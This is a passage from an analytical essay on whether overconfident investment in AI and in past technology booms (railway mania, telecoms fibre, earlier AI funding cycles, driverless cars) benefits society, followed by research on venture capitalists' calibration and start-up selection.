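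Their best evidence is that customers currently want more computing power than suppliers can provide. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in November 2026 that it was largely sold out through 2027. Rental prices for its older chips had risen 30–50% in a quarter, as Thoelcke (2026) reported in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*. Oracle was using 97.9% of its AI chips and renewing expired contracts at 20% higher prices. At least while the shortage lasts, these figures count against Burry's claim that chips lose their economic value quickly.

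But high demand doesn't guarantee a profit. CoreWeave still lost money in the quarter, and when Thoelcke wrote, its shares were down 23% for the year and Oracle's 34%. Some customers are AI developers that pay with investors' money, so their demand could shrink if funding did. A shortage through 2027 would help pay for chips, but it is much weaker evidence that a building will earn back its cost over 20 years.

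### Why uncertainty can justify high prices

The economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi defended booms on different grounds in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006), arguing that a company can be worth more when investors know less about how profitable it will become.

Uncertainty about a company's growth rate can raise its value because growth compounds. Suppose a company earns $1 billion a year. If investors know that profits will grow by 10% a year, they expect $4.2 billion in year 15. If growth is equally likely to be 0% or 20% a year, the average growth rate is still 10%, but expected profit is $8.2 billion, the average of $1 billion and $15.4 billion. Investors who care mostly about distant profits could sensibly pay almost twice as much for the company with uncertain growth.

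If they then learn that growth will be zero, they must cut their year-15 forecast by 88%, and the share price will collapse. But $8.2 billion was the correct average given what they knew before. The collapse would not show that they had been irrational or badly calibrated, since they had given the bad outcome a 50% chance.

Pástor and Veronesi calculated how much uncertainty would explain Nasdaq prices at their peak in 2000, and found the amount high but plausible. The same amount could also explain why the shares were so volatile, since news changes prices more when investors know little. Checking volatility matters because, in their model, enough uncertainty could explain almost any price.

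*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) explains why shares may fall even when a technology succeeds. At first few companies use the technology, so investors can spread the risk by owning other assets. As the whole economy comes to depend on it, investors can no longer avoid the risk, so they will hold the shares only at a lower price. Good news about the technology pushes prices up first, and the growing risk later pulls them down. In hindsight this looks like a bubble, but nobody could have predicted the fall at the time. Pástor and Veronesi found patterns consistent with this in the spread of American railways before the Civil War and of the internet.

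Their work shows that investors can judge well and still pay high prices before a crash, but not that today's AI investors have judged well, and a single boom can't settle whether they have. The argument also fits shares much better than loans. A lender receives the same interest whether the borrower grows by 10% or 20% a year, so uncertainty about growth only adds to the risk of default. The owner of a data centre is somewhere in between, because the building can hold a limited number of chips and exceptional demand helps mainly by raising rents.

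### Paying in stages

If funders can stop paying when a project goes badly, they can also justify backing one that is unlikely to succeed. Suppose a start-up needs $100 million and has a 10% chance of returning $800 million. An investor who must pay everything at the start would get back $80 million on average, a loss of $20 million.

Now suppose $10 million will pay for a prototype, which has a 20% chance of working. If it works, the investor pays the other $90 million for a 50% chance of the $800 million. The overall chance of success is still 10%, but the investor's expected spending is $28 million, because the project ends after the prototype in four cases out of five. The expected profit is $52 million.

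Venture capitalists usually invest in stages. In a 1995 study of 794 venture-backed companies, Paul Gompers found that investors reviewed a company more often when it had few physical assets or spent heavily on research. Because investors can stop between rounds, the total of all planned rounds overstates how much they have staked on the first forecast. But staging works only if investors are willing to stop, and an overconfident investor may read a weak prototype as a near success.

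A data centre is harder to stop partway, since a half-finished one earns nothing. Suppose a company has spent $6 billion on a data centre and needs $4 billion more to finish it. It now expects the finished centre to be worth $6 billion, and could sell the unfinished site for $1 billion. Finishing would bring in $2 billion after the remaining cost, compared with $1 billion from selling. The company should therefore finish, even though it will lose $4 billion overall, so continued construction doesn't prove that managers are still optimistic. A company can keep some flexibility by buying chips later than buildings, but purchase commitments and long leases reduce it.

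When a project is hard to reverse, uncertainty can be a reason to wait, as Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explained in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Suppose a $10 billion data centre will be worth either $16 billion or $6 billion, with equal chances, and the company will know which in a year. Building now gives an expected profit of $1 billion. Waiting, and building only if the news is good, gives an expected profit of $3 billion. The company should build now only if a year's delay would cost it more than $2 billion, perhaps because customers would sign long contracts with a rival. Porat's remark that it will be "too late" implies that delay is this expensive. She may be right, given a shortage of computing power, but the claim needs separate evidence.

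### The view that investors still underrate AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is the best-known investor who thinks other investors underestimate AI. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, an essay in which he extrapolated from past growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms to predict human-level AI by 2027. He then started a hedge fund of the same name.

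In a letter to investors dated 24 November 2026, Aschenbrenner predicted "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, according to Dina's *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence’ in 2028* (2026). 晓静's *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (2026) reports that he expects AI to make about three normal years of progress in 2027. He estimates that share prices allow for only 0.3 to 0.6 of a normal year's progress. 凤凰网's *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026) gives that estimate and his forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic will together reach more than $1 trillion of annualised revenue by the end of 2027. Professional investors mostly expect $120–200 billion for Anthropic.

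The letter gives two ways to reach $1 trillion. AI could replace a small part of the roughly $30 trillion that the world pays office workers each year, or 50,000 businesses could each pay about $20 million a year. These examples make the sum easier to imagine but don't show that customers will pay it within about a year. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that he assumed the curve behind his forecast of automated research at Anthropic rather than fitting it to data. His fund would also profit if others came to agree with him, since Anthropic is its largest private holding.

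Forecasters without such a large stake have reached similar views about the technology. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Roughly, this is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) bases this revised forecast largely on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR thinks Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration.

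That estimate is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the past rate. The forecasters' record is another reason for some caution. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed they had predicted, later revised to about 75%. Still, anyone who had expected AI to stall was further off.

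Even a correct forecast of superintelligence wouldn't show which shares to buy. Suppose an AI company costs $1 trillion and will be worth $500 billion if AI improves gradually, or $10 trillion if superintelligence arrives soon. Leaving aside interest, buying it pays if the chance of superintelligence is above about 5%. But if the company has only a one-in-five chance of keeping its lead after superintelligence arrives, and will be worthless if it loses that lead, the chance of superintelligence must be above about 33%. Aschenbrenner expects most existing companies to lose value, and he has turned against Nvidia, even though much of the boom's spending has gone to its chips.

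His fund's results show how an investor can make money from a forecast and still take far too much risk on it. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) reports that the fund gained 439% in the first half of 2026, which turned each dollar into $5.39. The fund then lost 65% in the third quarter, which left January investors with $1.89 for each dollar they had put in and those who joined at the end of June with 35 cents.

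Aschenbrenner's fund had reportedly borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own (Roytburg, 2026, *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*). A fund that borrows three dollars for each of its own loses all its investors' money if its holdings fall by 25%. In July memory-chip shares fell by about 30%, and his lenders demanded more collateral. He sold shares to raise it, which pushed prices down further, and finally sold most of his public portfolio to the hedge fund Citadel at more than 10% below market value.

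The shares Aschenbrenner had sold jumped by 15–29% about a day later, according to 虎嗅网's *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026). The finance professor Aswath Damodaran blamed the size of the positions that Aschenbrenner's conviction led him to take, rather than the bet on AI. Aschenbrenner has since stopped borrowing and is hiring a chief risk officer. He told investors that he would accept volatility but never again risk the fund's survival, "even if we are totally wrong".

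## The case that overconfident funding does good, tested on past technology booms

Those who welcome overconfidence among AI's funders argue that a technology boom leaves everyone else with infrastructure and knowledge, even though investors lose money. In October 2025 Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called AI "a kind of industrial bubble, as opposed to financial bubbles", according to Fortune (2025). He compared it with the biotechnology boom of the 1990s, which lost investors money but produced some life-saving drugs. PPC Land's *Bezos compares AI investment surge to internet bubble at Italian Tech Week* quotes him calling a banking bubble like the one before 2008 "just bad".

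Earlier booms offer a way to test whether overconfident funding does good. Showing that something useful survived a crash isn't enough, because the same thing might have come anyway, a few years later and at lower cost.

### How investors' losses can benefit others

Companies that do research capture only part of its value. Morck (2021) puts the return to society at several times the return to the company, so companies do less research than would be best for society. A mania that floods a new technology with money could partly correct this, even though the investors lose money.

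A project might cost $100 million, return $80 million to its investors and bring another $150 million of benefits to customers and to rivals who copy it. Well-calibrated investors would refuse to fund it. Investors who wrongly expected $120 million would fund it and lose $20 million, but society as a whole would gain $130 million. If the benefits to others were only $10 million, society would lose $10 million. Society can also lose if the project takes engineers away from a better one.

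Investors' losses can exceed society's. If someone buys a share for $100 and the price falls to $20, the seller is better off by the $80 that the buyer lost. Society loses the labour and materials that went into things nobody wants.

The economist Carlota Perez gave the best-known historical version of the argument. She identifies five technological revolutions since the late 18th century, according to The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025). Each begins with an "installation" phase, in which speculation and disruption build the new infrastructure. A crash follows, and then a "deployment" phase, in which the technology spreads through the economy and many more people benefit. In August 2025 she said that today's cycle was "no different", according to her website. But five cases is a small sample, and Perez treats AI as an extension of the computing revolution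 that began in the 1970s. That revolution already had a large crash in 2000, so it isn't obvious why her theory should predict another.

William Janeway, an economist and venture capitalist, uses the term "productive bubbles" for booms that pay for technologies whose returns nobody could have known in advance. In *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* (2012), he distinguished bubbles by whether they paid for something useful and whether banks had financed them. The summary of Janeway's *Pinpointing The AI Bubble's Economic Fundamentals* (2025) warns that growing evidence suggests speculation in AI is outpacing productivity gains.

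Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber, in *Boom* (2024), stress that shared optimism helps companies coordinate. A power company won't build for data centres that may never open, and a data-centre owner won't build without power. If both are overconfident, both build, and each was right to rely on the other. Shared optimism can therefore make itself true, in which case it was not badly calibrated. Hobart and Huber's examples include the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which are weak evidence about investors because governments paid for both and neither had to make a profit. Both are also famous successes, so they don't show how often such optimism fails.

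Competition during a boom can produce knowledge that outlasts the companies. Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* cites a feature that Microsoft added to its web browser in 1999 while trying to beat Netscape. The feature let a page update without reloading, which made office work in a browser practical and eventually weakened Microsoft's own hold on office software.

### Overconfident pioneers and cautious followers

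In *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs* (2001), the economists Antonio Bernardo and Ivo Welch model a group in which overconfident people do worse than others, but their mistakes and successes give the rest of the group information it would otherwise lack.

The argument starts with herding. In a simple example, investors decide one after another whether a technology will work. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and each can see what earlier investors chose but not why. The first two follow their own evidence. If they agree, the third should copy them even when her own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after her should do the same, so later choices add no new information. If the first two disagree, the process starts again with the third. The herd is wrong about 16% of the time, however many investors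 join it.

Suppose the first 21 investors are overconfident, so each trusts their own evidence over everyone else's. Each is wrong 30% of the time, about twice as often as a member of the herd. But their choices give observers 21 independent pieces of evidence, and the majority is wrong less than 3% of the time. If more than about two dozen people then follow the majority, the whole group makes fewer mistakes than it would have by herding.

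Bernardo and Welch conclude that overconfidence helps a group only up to a point. Overconfident people fail more often, and if everybody ignores everybody else, nobody uses the information others provide. The best share of overconfident people depends on the size of the group, the accuracy of private evidence and the degree of overconfidence.

Overprecision is the error that helps in this model. An investor who is too sure that a technology will fail reveals as much information as one who is too sure that it will succeed. The model therefore gives little support to a boom in which funders copy one another. A company that builds data centres mainly because its rivals are behaves like the herd. An overconfident backer of an unusual chip or an unfashionable research method more closely resembles Bernardo and Welch's entrepreneur.

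### British railways in the 1840s

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko has studied Britain's Railway Mania in more detail than almost anyone. In the peak year, 1847, investors put about £44 million into railways, when the government's whole budget was about £50 million. Nearly all the money came from private individuals, including Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters.

Railway revenue was about £6 million in 1845. According to Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), investors implicitly expected it to reach £60 million by 1850 or 1852. It reached £15 million in 1852. Odlyzko thinks investors would have been fairly happy with £30 million. The expected £60 million would have been more than a tenth of the British economy and as large as the whole tax burden. Hardly anyone saw the problem, although they could have found it by adding up the plans and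 checking public figures.

The forecasts for individual railway lines were wrong about both costs and revenue. The East Anglian Railway was one of the worse cases. The table uses figures from *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012).

| | Promised | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost per mile, new lines generally | about £20,000 | about £30,000–40,000 |
| Yearly revenue per mile, new lines generally | about £2,000 | mostly £1,000–1,500 |
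| Construction cost per mile, East Anglian | £8,786 | £18,342 |
| Yearly revenue per mile, East Anglian | £1,070 | £687 in 1855 |

Railway promoters had in effect offered yearly revenue equal to 10% of the construction cost, before running expenses, but the new lines brought in roughly 2.5% to 5%. An index of railway shares fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Charlotte Brontë wrote that her shares, originally £50, had risen to £120 and then fallen to £20. Companies kept building after their shareholders had lost hope, because a finished line would at least earn something.

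The country kept the railways, and mileage in service rose from 2,240 in 1844 to 6,890 in 1851. Demand eventually caught up with the network, and by 1905 railway revenue was £109 million a year. The network peaked at about 24,000 miles in the early 1920s. Enthusiasts had expected 20,000–30,000 miles by 1850 or 1851, so they were roughly right about its eventual size but about 70 years too early.

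It is harder to say how much of this Britain owed to overconfidence. Traffic was growing steadily, so companies would probably have built many of the same lines later, at a profit. Haste also produced a bad layout. Odlyzko estimates that 25–35% of the network's mileage was wasted, and he attributes much of that waste to mistaken ideas about demand in the 1830s and 1840s. But he thinks central planners would probably have done worse, since nearly everyone shared those ideas. On that evidence, the mania gave Britain a national network some years earlier, at a high price.

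The investors of the 1840s had also learned the wrong lesson from the boom of the 1830s. For six lines that promoters planned in 1836, revenue in 1843 was 80% of the forecast, and by 1845 growth had probably brought it to within 5–10%. But construction had cost twice the estimate, and in 1843 the lines earned 4.5% on their capital instead of the promised 10.3%. Even so, Odlyzko (2010) argues in *This time is different* that the 1830s boom was profitable for investors in the end.

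People then came to believe, falsely, that railway traffic always exceeded expectations, and few checked. The forecasting method had worked in the 1830s only because its errors happened to cancel out. For example, it ignored the natural growth of traffic, but investors generally overestimated travel between distant cities. The average journey was only 15 miles. Because the 1830s boom had ended well, investors trusted a bad method and then staked far more money on it.

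### Telecoms in the 1990s

In the late 1990s telecoms companies laid fibre-optic cable believing that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.6-fold a year. This had been roughly true in 1995 and 1996, when traffic on American networks grew about a hundredfold in two years. Growth then slowed to about twofold a year, but people kept repeating the old figure. The US Department of Commerce published it in April 1998 and attributed it to UUNET, a network operator owned by the telecoms company WorldCom. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. Odlyzko quotes this in *Internet growth* as an example of serious observers repeating the myth.

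Traffic that grows 12.6-fold a year is about 2,000 times larger after three years, while traffic that doubles each year is eight times larger. A company that built for the faster rate and got the slower one would have about 250 times the capacity it needed. No company overbuilt by quite that much, but Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) say in *Growth of the Internet* that the telecom crash of 2000 came when investors realised that existing and planned capacity greatly exceeded demand.

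Part of the error came from confusing network capacity with traffic. UUNET's claims between 1998 and 2000 seem to have been mostly about how fast its network was growing. Listeners who thought they were about customers' use were treating the company's own construction as evidence of demand.

Shareholders and lenders lost heavily. Global Crossing and WorldCom both went bankrupt in 2002, and WorldCom had also committed a huge accounting fraud. But the cables stayed in the ground, and new owners bought many of them for a fraction of what they had cost. Engineers also learned to send more signals through the same fibre by replacing the equipment at each end. Cheap capacity then helped internet companies grow.

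At the same time, European telecoms companies made the mistake of paying governments roughly €100 billion for licences to use radio frequencies for third-generation mobile phones, about as much as American companies spent on long-distance fibre. Unlike the spending on fibre, the auctions moved money from telecoms investors to governments without building anything, and they left the companies with less to spend on networks.

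### AI's earlier funding cycles

Governments, more than stock markets, drove AI's early booms and busts. In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to review the field. His 1973 report concluded that no part of AI research had had the large effect its advocates had promised. Programs that solved small puzzles failed on real problems because the number of possibilities they had to search grew explosively. British funding shrank to a few universities. Lighthill was largely right about the earlier promises, but ten years later the government reversed course and set up the £350 million Alvey programme for advanced computing.

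The change came from Japan, whose trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982, a ten-year plan for computers that would draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge and converse in ordinary language. The ministry spent a little under ¥57 billion. The engineers built working machines with many processors, but ordinary computers had meanwhile become so fast and cheap that few customers wanted specialised ones. Japanese taxpayers bore the loss. The project left trained researchers and some free software, but no new industry.

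DARPA, the American military's research agency, also responded to Japan. Its Strategic Computing Initiative spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on AI and the computers to run it. The planners wanted a vehicle that could drive itself across a battlefield, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The program did not produce the general machine intelligence they had hoped for, and DARPA cut back the vehicle project in the late 1980s.

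The money nevertheless paid for early work on self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University. In 1995 one of the university's vehicles steered itself for about 98% of a journey from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while its passengers worked the accelerator and brakes. DARPA also said that one AI program, which planned military transport during the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, had repaid the agency's previous 30 years of spending on AI. DARPA was judging its own work, but if it was even roughly right, public research can have the same skewed payoff as venture capital.

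Private companies had their own boom in expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of hand-written rules to a narrow task. By 1986, an expert system that checked customers' orders was saving the computer maker Digital Equipment an estimated $40 million a year. Companies spent heavily on similar systems and on special computers to run them. But the rules were expensive to keep up to date, and the programs failed on cases their developers had not foreseen. The market for the special computers collapsed in 1987, when general-purpose machines could do the same work for less. Symbolics, the leading manufacturer, went bankrupt in 1993. Its investors had funded hardware that became obsolete, but businesses still use software based on hand-written rules.

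Past AI booms and busts are mixed evidence for the argument that bubbles can be productive. Neural networks, the method behind today's AI, got only a small part of the funding and developed slowly throughout. The network behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition ran on graphics chips developed for video games. It was trained on more than a million labelled pictures from the internet, so the dot-com boom may have done more for modern AI than the AI boom of the 1980s did.

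### Driverless cars

Driverless cars show how funders can be right about a technology but wrong about when it will pay. In 2016 John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrongly predicted that driverless cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said, also wrongly, that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

Carmakers lost billions of dollars on self-driving cars. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI in 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. General Motors stopped funding robotaxis at its subsidiary Cruise in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

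Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, kept going. By April 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week, and in February 2026 it raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. Anyone who concluded from the closures that the technology would never work was also wrong.

A delay can turn a good investment into a bad one. An investor who requires 10% a year and pays $50 million for a project that returns $100 million after five years makes a profit worth $12 million today. If the $100 million arrives after ten years instead, the investor makes a loss worth $11 million today. The investor may also run out of money before then. Waymo survived partly because Alphabet could keep funding it.

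The failed companies left engineers with useful experience and helped create a market for cheaper sensors. They also tried different approaches, the kind of experimentation that is valuable in Bernardo and Welch's model. But Waymo started before most of them and might have succeeded without them, so the recovery is weak evidence that the industry needed so much funding from overconfident investors.

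### What happened across many technologies

Famous booms are a poor sample for testing whether overconfident funding does good, because people remember booms in things the country needed, such as railways, and soon forget booms in useless things. Two studies tried to avoid this bias by choosing the technologies before checking whether they had bubbles.

Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), examined 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970. They took the list from researchers studying long waves of economic growth, who had chosen the innovations for their importance and not for what happened to share prices. They then tested their conclusions on 30 later technologies, including the internet and keyhole surgery.

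They count a rise and fall in prices as a bubble only if many inexperienced investors had joined the market and a shared story had encouraged them. Radio qualifies. A share in the Radio Corporation of America cost $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. Goldfarb and Kirsch identify four conditions that make a bubble more likely:

- uncertainty about who will profit and how
- companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on the new technology
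- a persuasive story about its future
- inexperienced investors who are able to buy the shares

Many important technologies developed without a bubble. Goldfarb and Kirsch found no speculation in insulin, although it saved the lives of diabetic children. Lasers and FM radio are other examples, according to an article quoted in *Heuristics for assessing how much of a bubble AI is in*. A technology can evidently get funding without overconfident crowds.

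Goldfarb and Kirsch also describe a bubble that probably did harm. In 1879 the inventor Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland, Ohio, with electric arc lamps. Wealthy local businessmen funded his company and held on to their shares, and no bubble formed there. In London, where small investors could buy shares easily and pay up to two weeks later, the same technology set off a speculative bubble in 1882. After it burst, Parliament, encouraged by the gas companies, passed a law that slowed the adoption of electric lighting. London lagged behind New York and Paris in electric lighting into the 1890s.

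Sorescu and colleagues (2018) take a more favourable view of bubbles in *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles*. They applied a statistical test to the share prices of companies behind 51 major innovations from 1825 to 2000 and found bubbles in 73% of cases. The bubbles were larger for more radical and more visible innovations. The companies typically raised new money from shareholders during the bubble, and raised more when it was bigger. Their shares also beat the market from the start of the bubble to its end.

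That last result doesn't mean most investors did well. If a share rises from $100 to $400 and falls back to $150 while the market gains 20%, someone who held it throughout beats the market, but someone who bought at the top loses 62.5%. Calling all these episodes bubbles is also questionable, because Chen and colleagues got false alarms from a standard bubble test. Some of the 37 cases may have involved valuable companies whose prices rose too far for a while, with little harm done.

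Both studies show that bubbles often accompany important innovations and bring in money for the companies behind them, but not whether society needed the extra money. They also can't show how often a boom leaves something valuable behind, because their samples include only innovations that turned out to matter. Except in cases like Brush's lamps, they don't compare the same technology with and without a bubble.

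### Chips, debt and danger

AI spending could leave behind less lasting infrastructure than the railway or fibre booms did. *AI's double bubble trouble*, from the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, cites an estimate by the analysts Azeem Azhar and Nathan Warren that about a third of AI capital spending goes on short-lived assets such as chips, which stay useful for the most advanced work for about three years. Alphabet's and Microsoft's own figures for such equipment are about twice as high. Most of those chips would be worth little after a five-year slump, while a fibre cable would have been as good as new. Azhar and Warren add that fast depreciation may make investors more disciplined, because they have to earn their money back quickly.

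Buildings and power connections would last longer. So would research results, trained engineers and any models that developers had published for others to use. But using them would take more chips. Project Syndicate's *Why AI Is Unlike Previous Tech Booms* (2026) points out that Facebook could start with $500,000 partly because it built on free software, and argues that AI's need for capital will not fade as the industry matures. If that is right, the next generation of AI companies would benefit less from what a crash left behind than Facebook did after the dot-com crash.

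Debt is a more serious worry, because it can pass losses on to people who never invested in AI. When a share price collapses, shareholders lose money, and the damage may end there. But a bank with $5 of capital for every $100 of loans is insolvent once it loses 6% of them, and it may stop lending to unrelated businesses long before that. In *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor studied 17 countries over about 140 years and found that asset-price bubbles did much more economic damage when credit had grown rapidly alongside them.

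Bezos and Janeway both accept this distinction, so their argument weakens as hyperscalers borrow more. Much of the recent borrowing is in bonds, which pension funds and insurers can hold to maturity without the risk of a bank run, but the Bank of England's worry about opaque financing still applies.

Finally, the productive-bubble argument treats faster progress as a benefit. For AI, this is true only if developers can make the technology safe in time. If overconfident funding brings a very capable system forward from 2040 to 2030, but the research needed to control it takes until 2035, the funding has made the system's arrival dangerous. The same money might speed up safety research too, so the result depends on whether it speeds up that research more than it speeds up the system's development.

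In Bernardo and Welch's model, overconfident people suffer from their own mistakes and the rest of the group learns from them. That is roughly what happened with the railway shareholders. But the model does not cover harm to people with no stake in the forecasts, such as the pedestrian whom an Uber test car killed in Arizona in 2018. A sufficiently severe AI accident could harm nearly everyone, and there might be no chance to apply the lesson afterwards.

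## How well venture capitalists judge start-ups

Researchers have studied venture capitalists' choices of start-ups by running experiments, examining one firm's private records and comparing investors with algorithms. The experiments come closest to measuring calibration, because the researchers looked at how sure the investors were. Most of the other studies test discrimination, meaning whether investors can tell better start-ups from worse ones. Hardly any of the evidence is specific to AI companies.

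### Confidence in the laboratory

Zacharakis and Shepherd (2001) reported the best-known experiment in *The nature of information and overconfidence on venture capitalists' decision making*. They tested 51 venture capitalists and found that 49 (96%) were significantly overconfident.

Zacharakis and Shepherd compared venture capitalists' confidence with their accuracy, and looked at how the amount and type of information affected both. *The potential of actuarial decision models* (Zacharakis and Meyer, 2000) probably describes the same experiment or a closely related one. In it, 53 venture capitalists examined information about 50 ventures and judged whether each would succeed or fail.

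More information made the investors more confident and less accurate. Zacharakis and Shepherd's explanation is that extra facts can contradict one another, which complicates the decision, and that people don't use all the facts even when they believe they have. Information in an unfamiliar format lowered the investors' confidence but lowered their accuracy even more.

The investors were overconfident when they predicted either a very high or a very low chance of success. This is called overprecision, and it needn't involve optimism. An investor might give ten companies a 90% chance of success and another ten a 10% chance, and then see six of the first group and four of the second succeed. She expected ten successes in total and got ten, but she was much too sure about each company. Such an investor will fund some weak companies and turn away some good ones.

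Zacharakis and Shepherd also say that overconfidence reduced accuracy, and their abstract gives the correlation between the two as 0.70. The figure is presumably −0.70, since a positive correlation would mean that more overconfident investors tended to be more accurate.

Even that is less informative than it looks. Researchers often define

overconfidence = average confidence − accuracy

If Zacharakis and Shepherd calculated overconfidence by subtracting accuracy from confidence, then accuracy is part of both quantities they correlated. When two investors are both 80% sure, and one is right 70% of the time and the other 50%, their overconfidence is 10 and 30 points, so the less accurate investor is automatically more overconfident. If confidence and accuracy varied equally among investors and were uncorrelated, the correlation between overconfidence and accuracy would be −1/√2, or about −0.71.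 The reported correlation could therefore come from arithmetic alone, and it doesn't show that a less confident investor would choose better companies. The finding that nearly all the investors were overconfident doesn't depend on this correlation.

How overconfident investors appear depends on the task. The investors judged written cases and had no money at stake. Unfamiliar formats reduce accuracy more than confidence, so an artificial exercise could make investors look more overconfident than they are at work.

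Shepherd, Zacharakis and Baron found in *VCs' decision processes* (2003) that experience helped venture capitalists' decisions only up to a point, after which more experience was associated with worse decisions. One possible reason is that experienced investors judge a new company by how well it matches companies they remember. Zacharakis and Shepherd point out that people recall their successes more easily than their failures.

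### Expected returns and target returns

Another way to look for overconfidence is to compare the returns investors anticipate with those they get. Graves and Ringuest (2018) did this in *Overconfidence and disappointment in venture capital decision making*, using models based on empirical data. They used the decision theorist David Bell's measure of disappointment, which is based on the gap between the payoff a person anticipated and the payoff they received. They concluded that the average venture capitalist will be substantially disappointed.

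It is hard to know what returns investors actually expect. Venture capitalists who state a required return ask on average for about 31% a year, or about 5.5 times their money. As forecasts for a whole fund, those figures would be far too optimistic, but many investors probably don't mean them that way.

A required return is partly a way to discount the founder's own projections. Suppose a founder projects that her company will be worth $100 million in five years. An investor who accepts the projection and wants 20% a year would value the company at $40 million today. Another investor thinks the company has only a one-in-three chance of reaching $100 million and will otherwise be worthless. He also wants 20% a year, so he values it at about $13 million. He could tell the founder that he doesn't believe her, or he could use her projection and say that his firm requires 50% a year, which also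 gives about $13 million.

The second approach is more polite and may get the investor a better deal. An investment of $5 million buys 38% of a company valued at $13 million after the investment, but only 12.5% of one valued at $40 million. An investor therefore has a reason to name a high target return even if he expects much less. A researcher who recorded a 50% target as the investor's forecast would mistake a quite sceptical investor for a severely overconfident one.

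Venture capitalists seem to know that founders' projections are too high. They report that fewer than 30% of the companies they back meet their projections.

Investors can be disappointed even when their estimates are sincere and not too optimistic overall, because they fund the companies they rate highest. Suppose 100 start-ups each have a 10% chance of success, and an investor's estimates average 10% with a standard deviation of three percentage points. Her highest estimate will typically be about 17.5%, but that company's chance of success is still 10%, so she will be disappointed on average if she takes her estimate at face value. This is the winner's curse again, but with one investor choosing among many companies.

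*Entrepreneurial Success and Failure* makes a similar argument about founders. In its model, fallible judgement leads too many people to start businesses even if all of them are underconfident. People who start businesses are also more confident than those who don't, so an investor who meets only founders meets an unusually confident group. Within that group, the founders who succeed are less confident than the ones who fail.

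The investor with 100 start-ups could avoid disappointment by lowering her estimate towards 10%. Graves and Ringuest's result may therefore mean that venture capitalists trust their estimates too much, that they are too optimistic about start-ups generally, or that they state targets they don't expect to reach.

### Whether investors pick the better start-ups

Firms' own records avoid the artificial setting of an experiment. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) examines one successful venture capital firm that scored its deals when it invested. The scores were unrelated to how the companies did.

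In *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, Jang and Kaplan (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about another firm, a very early-stage investor based in Chicago. Between August 2015 and December 2021, the firm considered 8,815 deals, scored 366 and funded 114. Jang and Kaplan had the whole list, so they could also follow the companies the firm rejected. The table shows what had happened by March 2024 to the start-ups in the American Midwest, where the firm invests.

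| Outcome | Not scored | Scored but not funded | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised at least $1 million | 24% | 61% | 88% |
| Raised at least $10 million | 7% | 15% | 32% |
| Raised at least $25 million | 3% | 5% | 13% |
| Raised at least $50 million | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Unsuccessful | 56% | 32% | 26% |

The firm evidently could tell better start-ups from worse ones, both when choosing which to examine and when choosing which to fund. But it did not reliably pick big successes, since about two-thirds of the companies it funded never raised $10 million. The funded companies failed less often than those the firm had scored and rejected, but that difference could be chance.

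The firm's help might explain some of the difference in results. Jang and Kaplan think selection is a more likely explanation, because the firm rarely took board seats and many of the companies it rejected got money and help from other venture capitalists.

The firm may also have relied partly on the judgement of other investors who had already found good companies. Investors who were considering the same deals brought it only 17% of the start-ups whose source is known, but 44% of those it scored. Half of the start-ups they brought went on to raise more than $1 million.

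Later funding is also a flawed measure of success because it depends on what other venture capitalists think. If they are all too optimistic about an industry, a firm that backs it will look skilled until the money runs out. Jang and Kaplan checked the measure against valuations at the end of 2022 by the firm they studied. The firm valued the median investment that had raised at least $10 million at three times its cost, and the median of the rest at its cost.

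But the measure missed the firm's biggest success, a company that raised less than $1 million and sold for almost 70 times what the firm had invested. If each of the 89 investments in this comparison is weighted equally, that company provided about a quarter of the total value.

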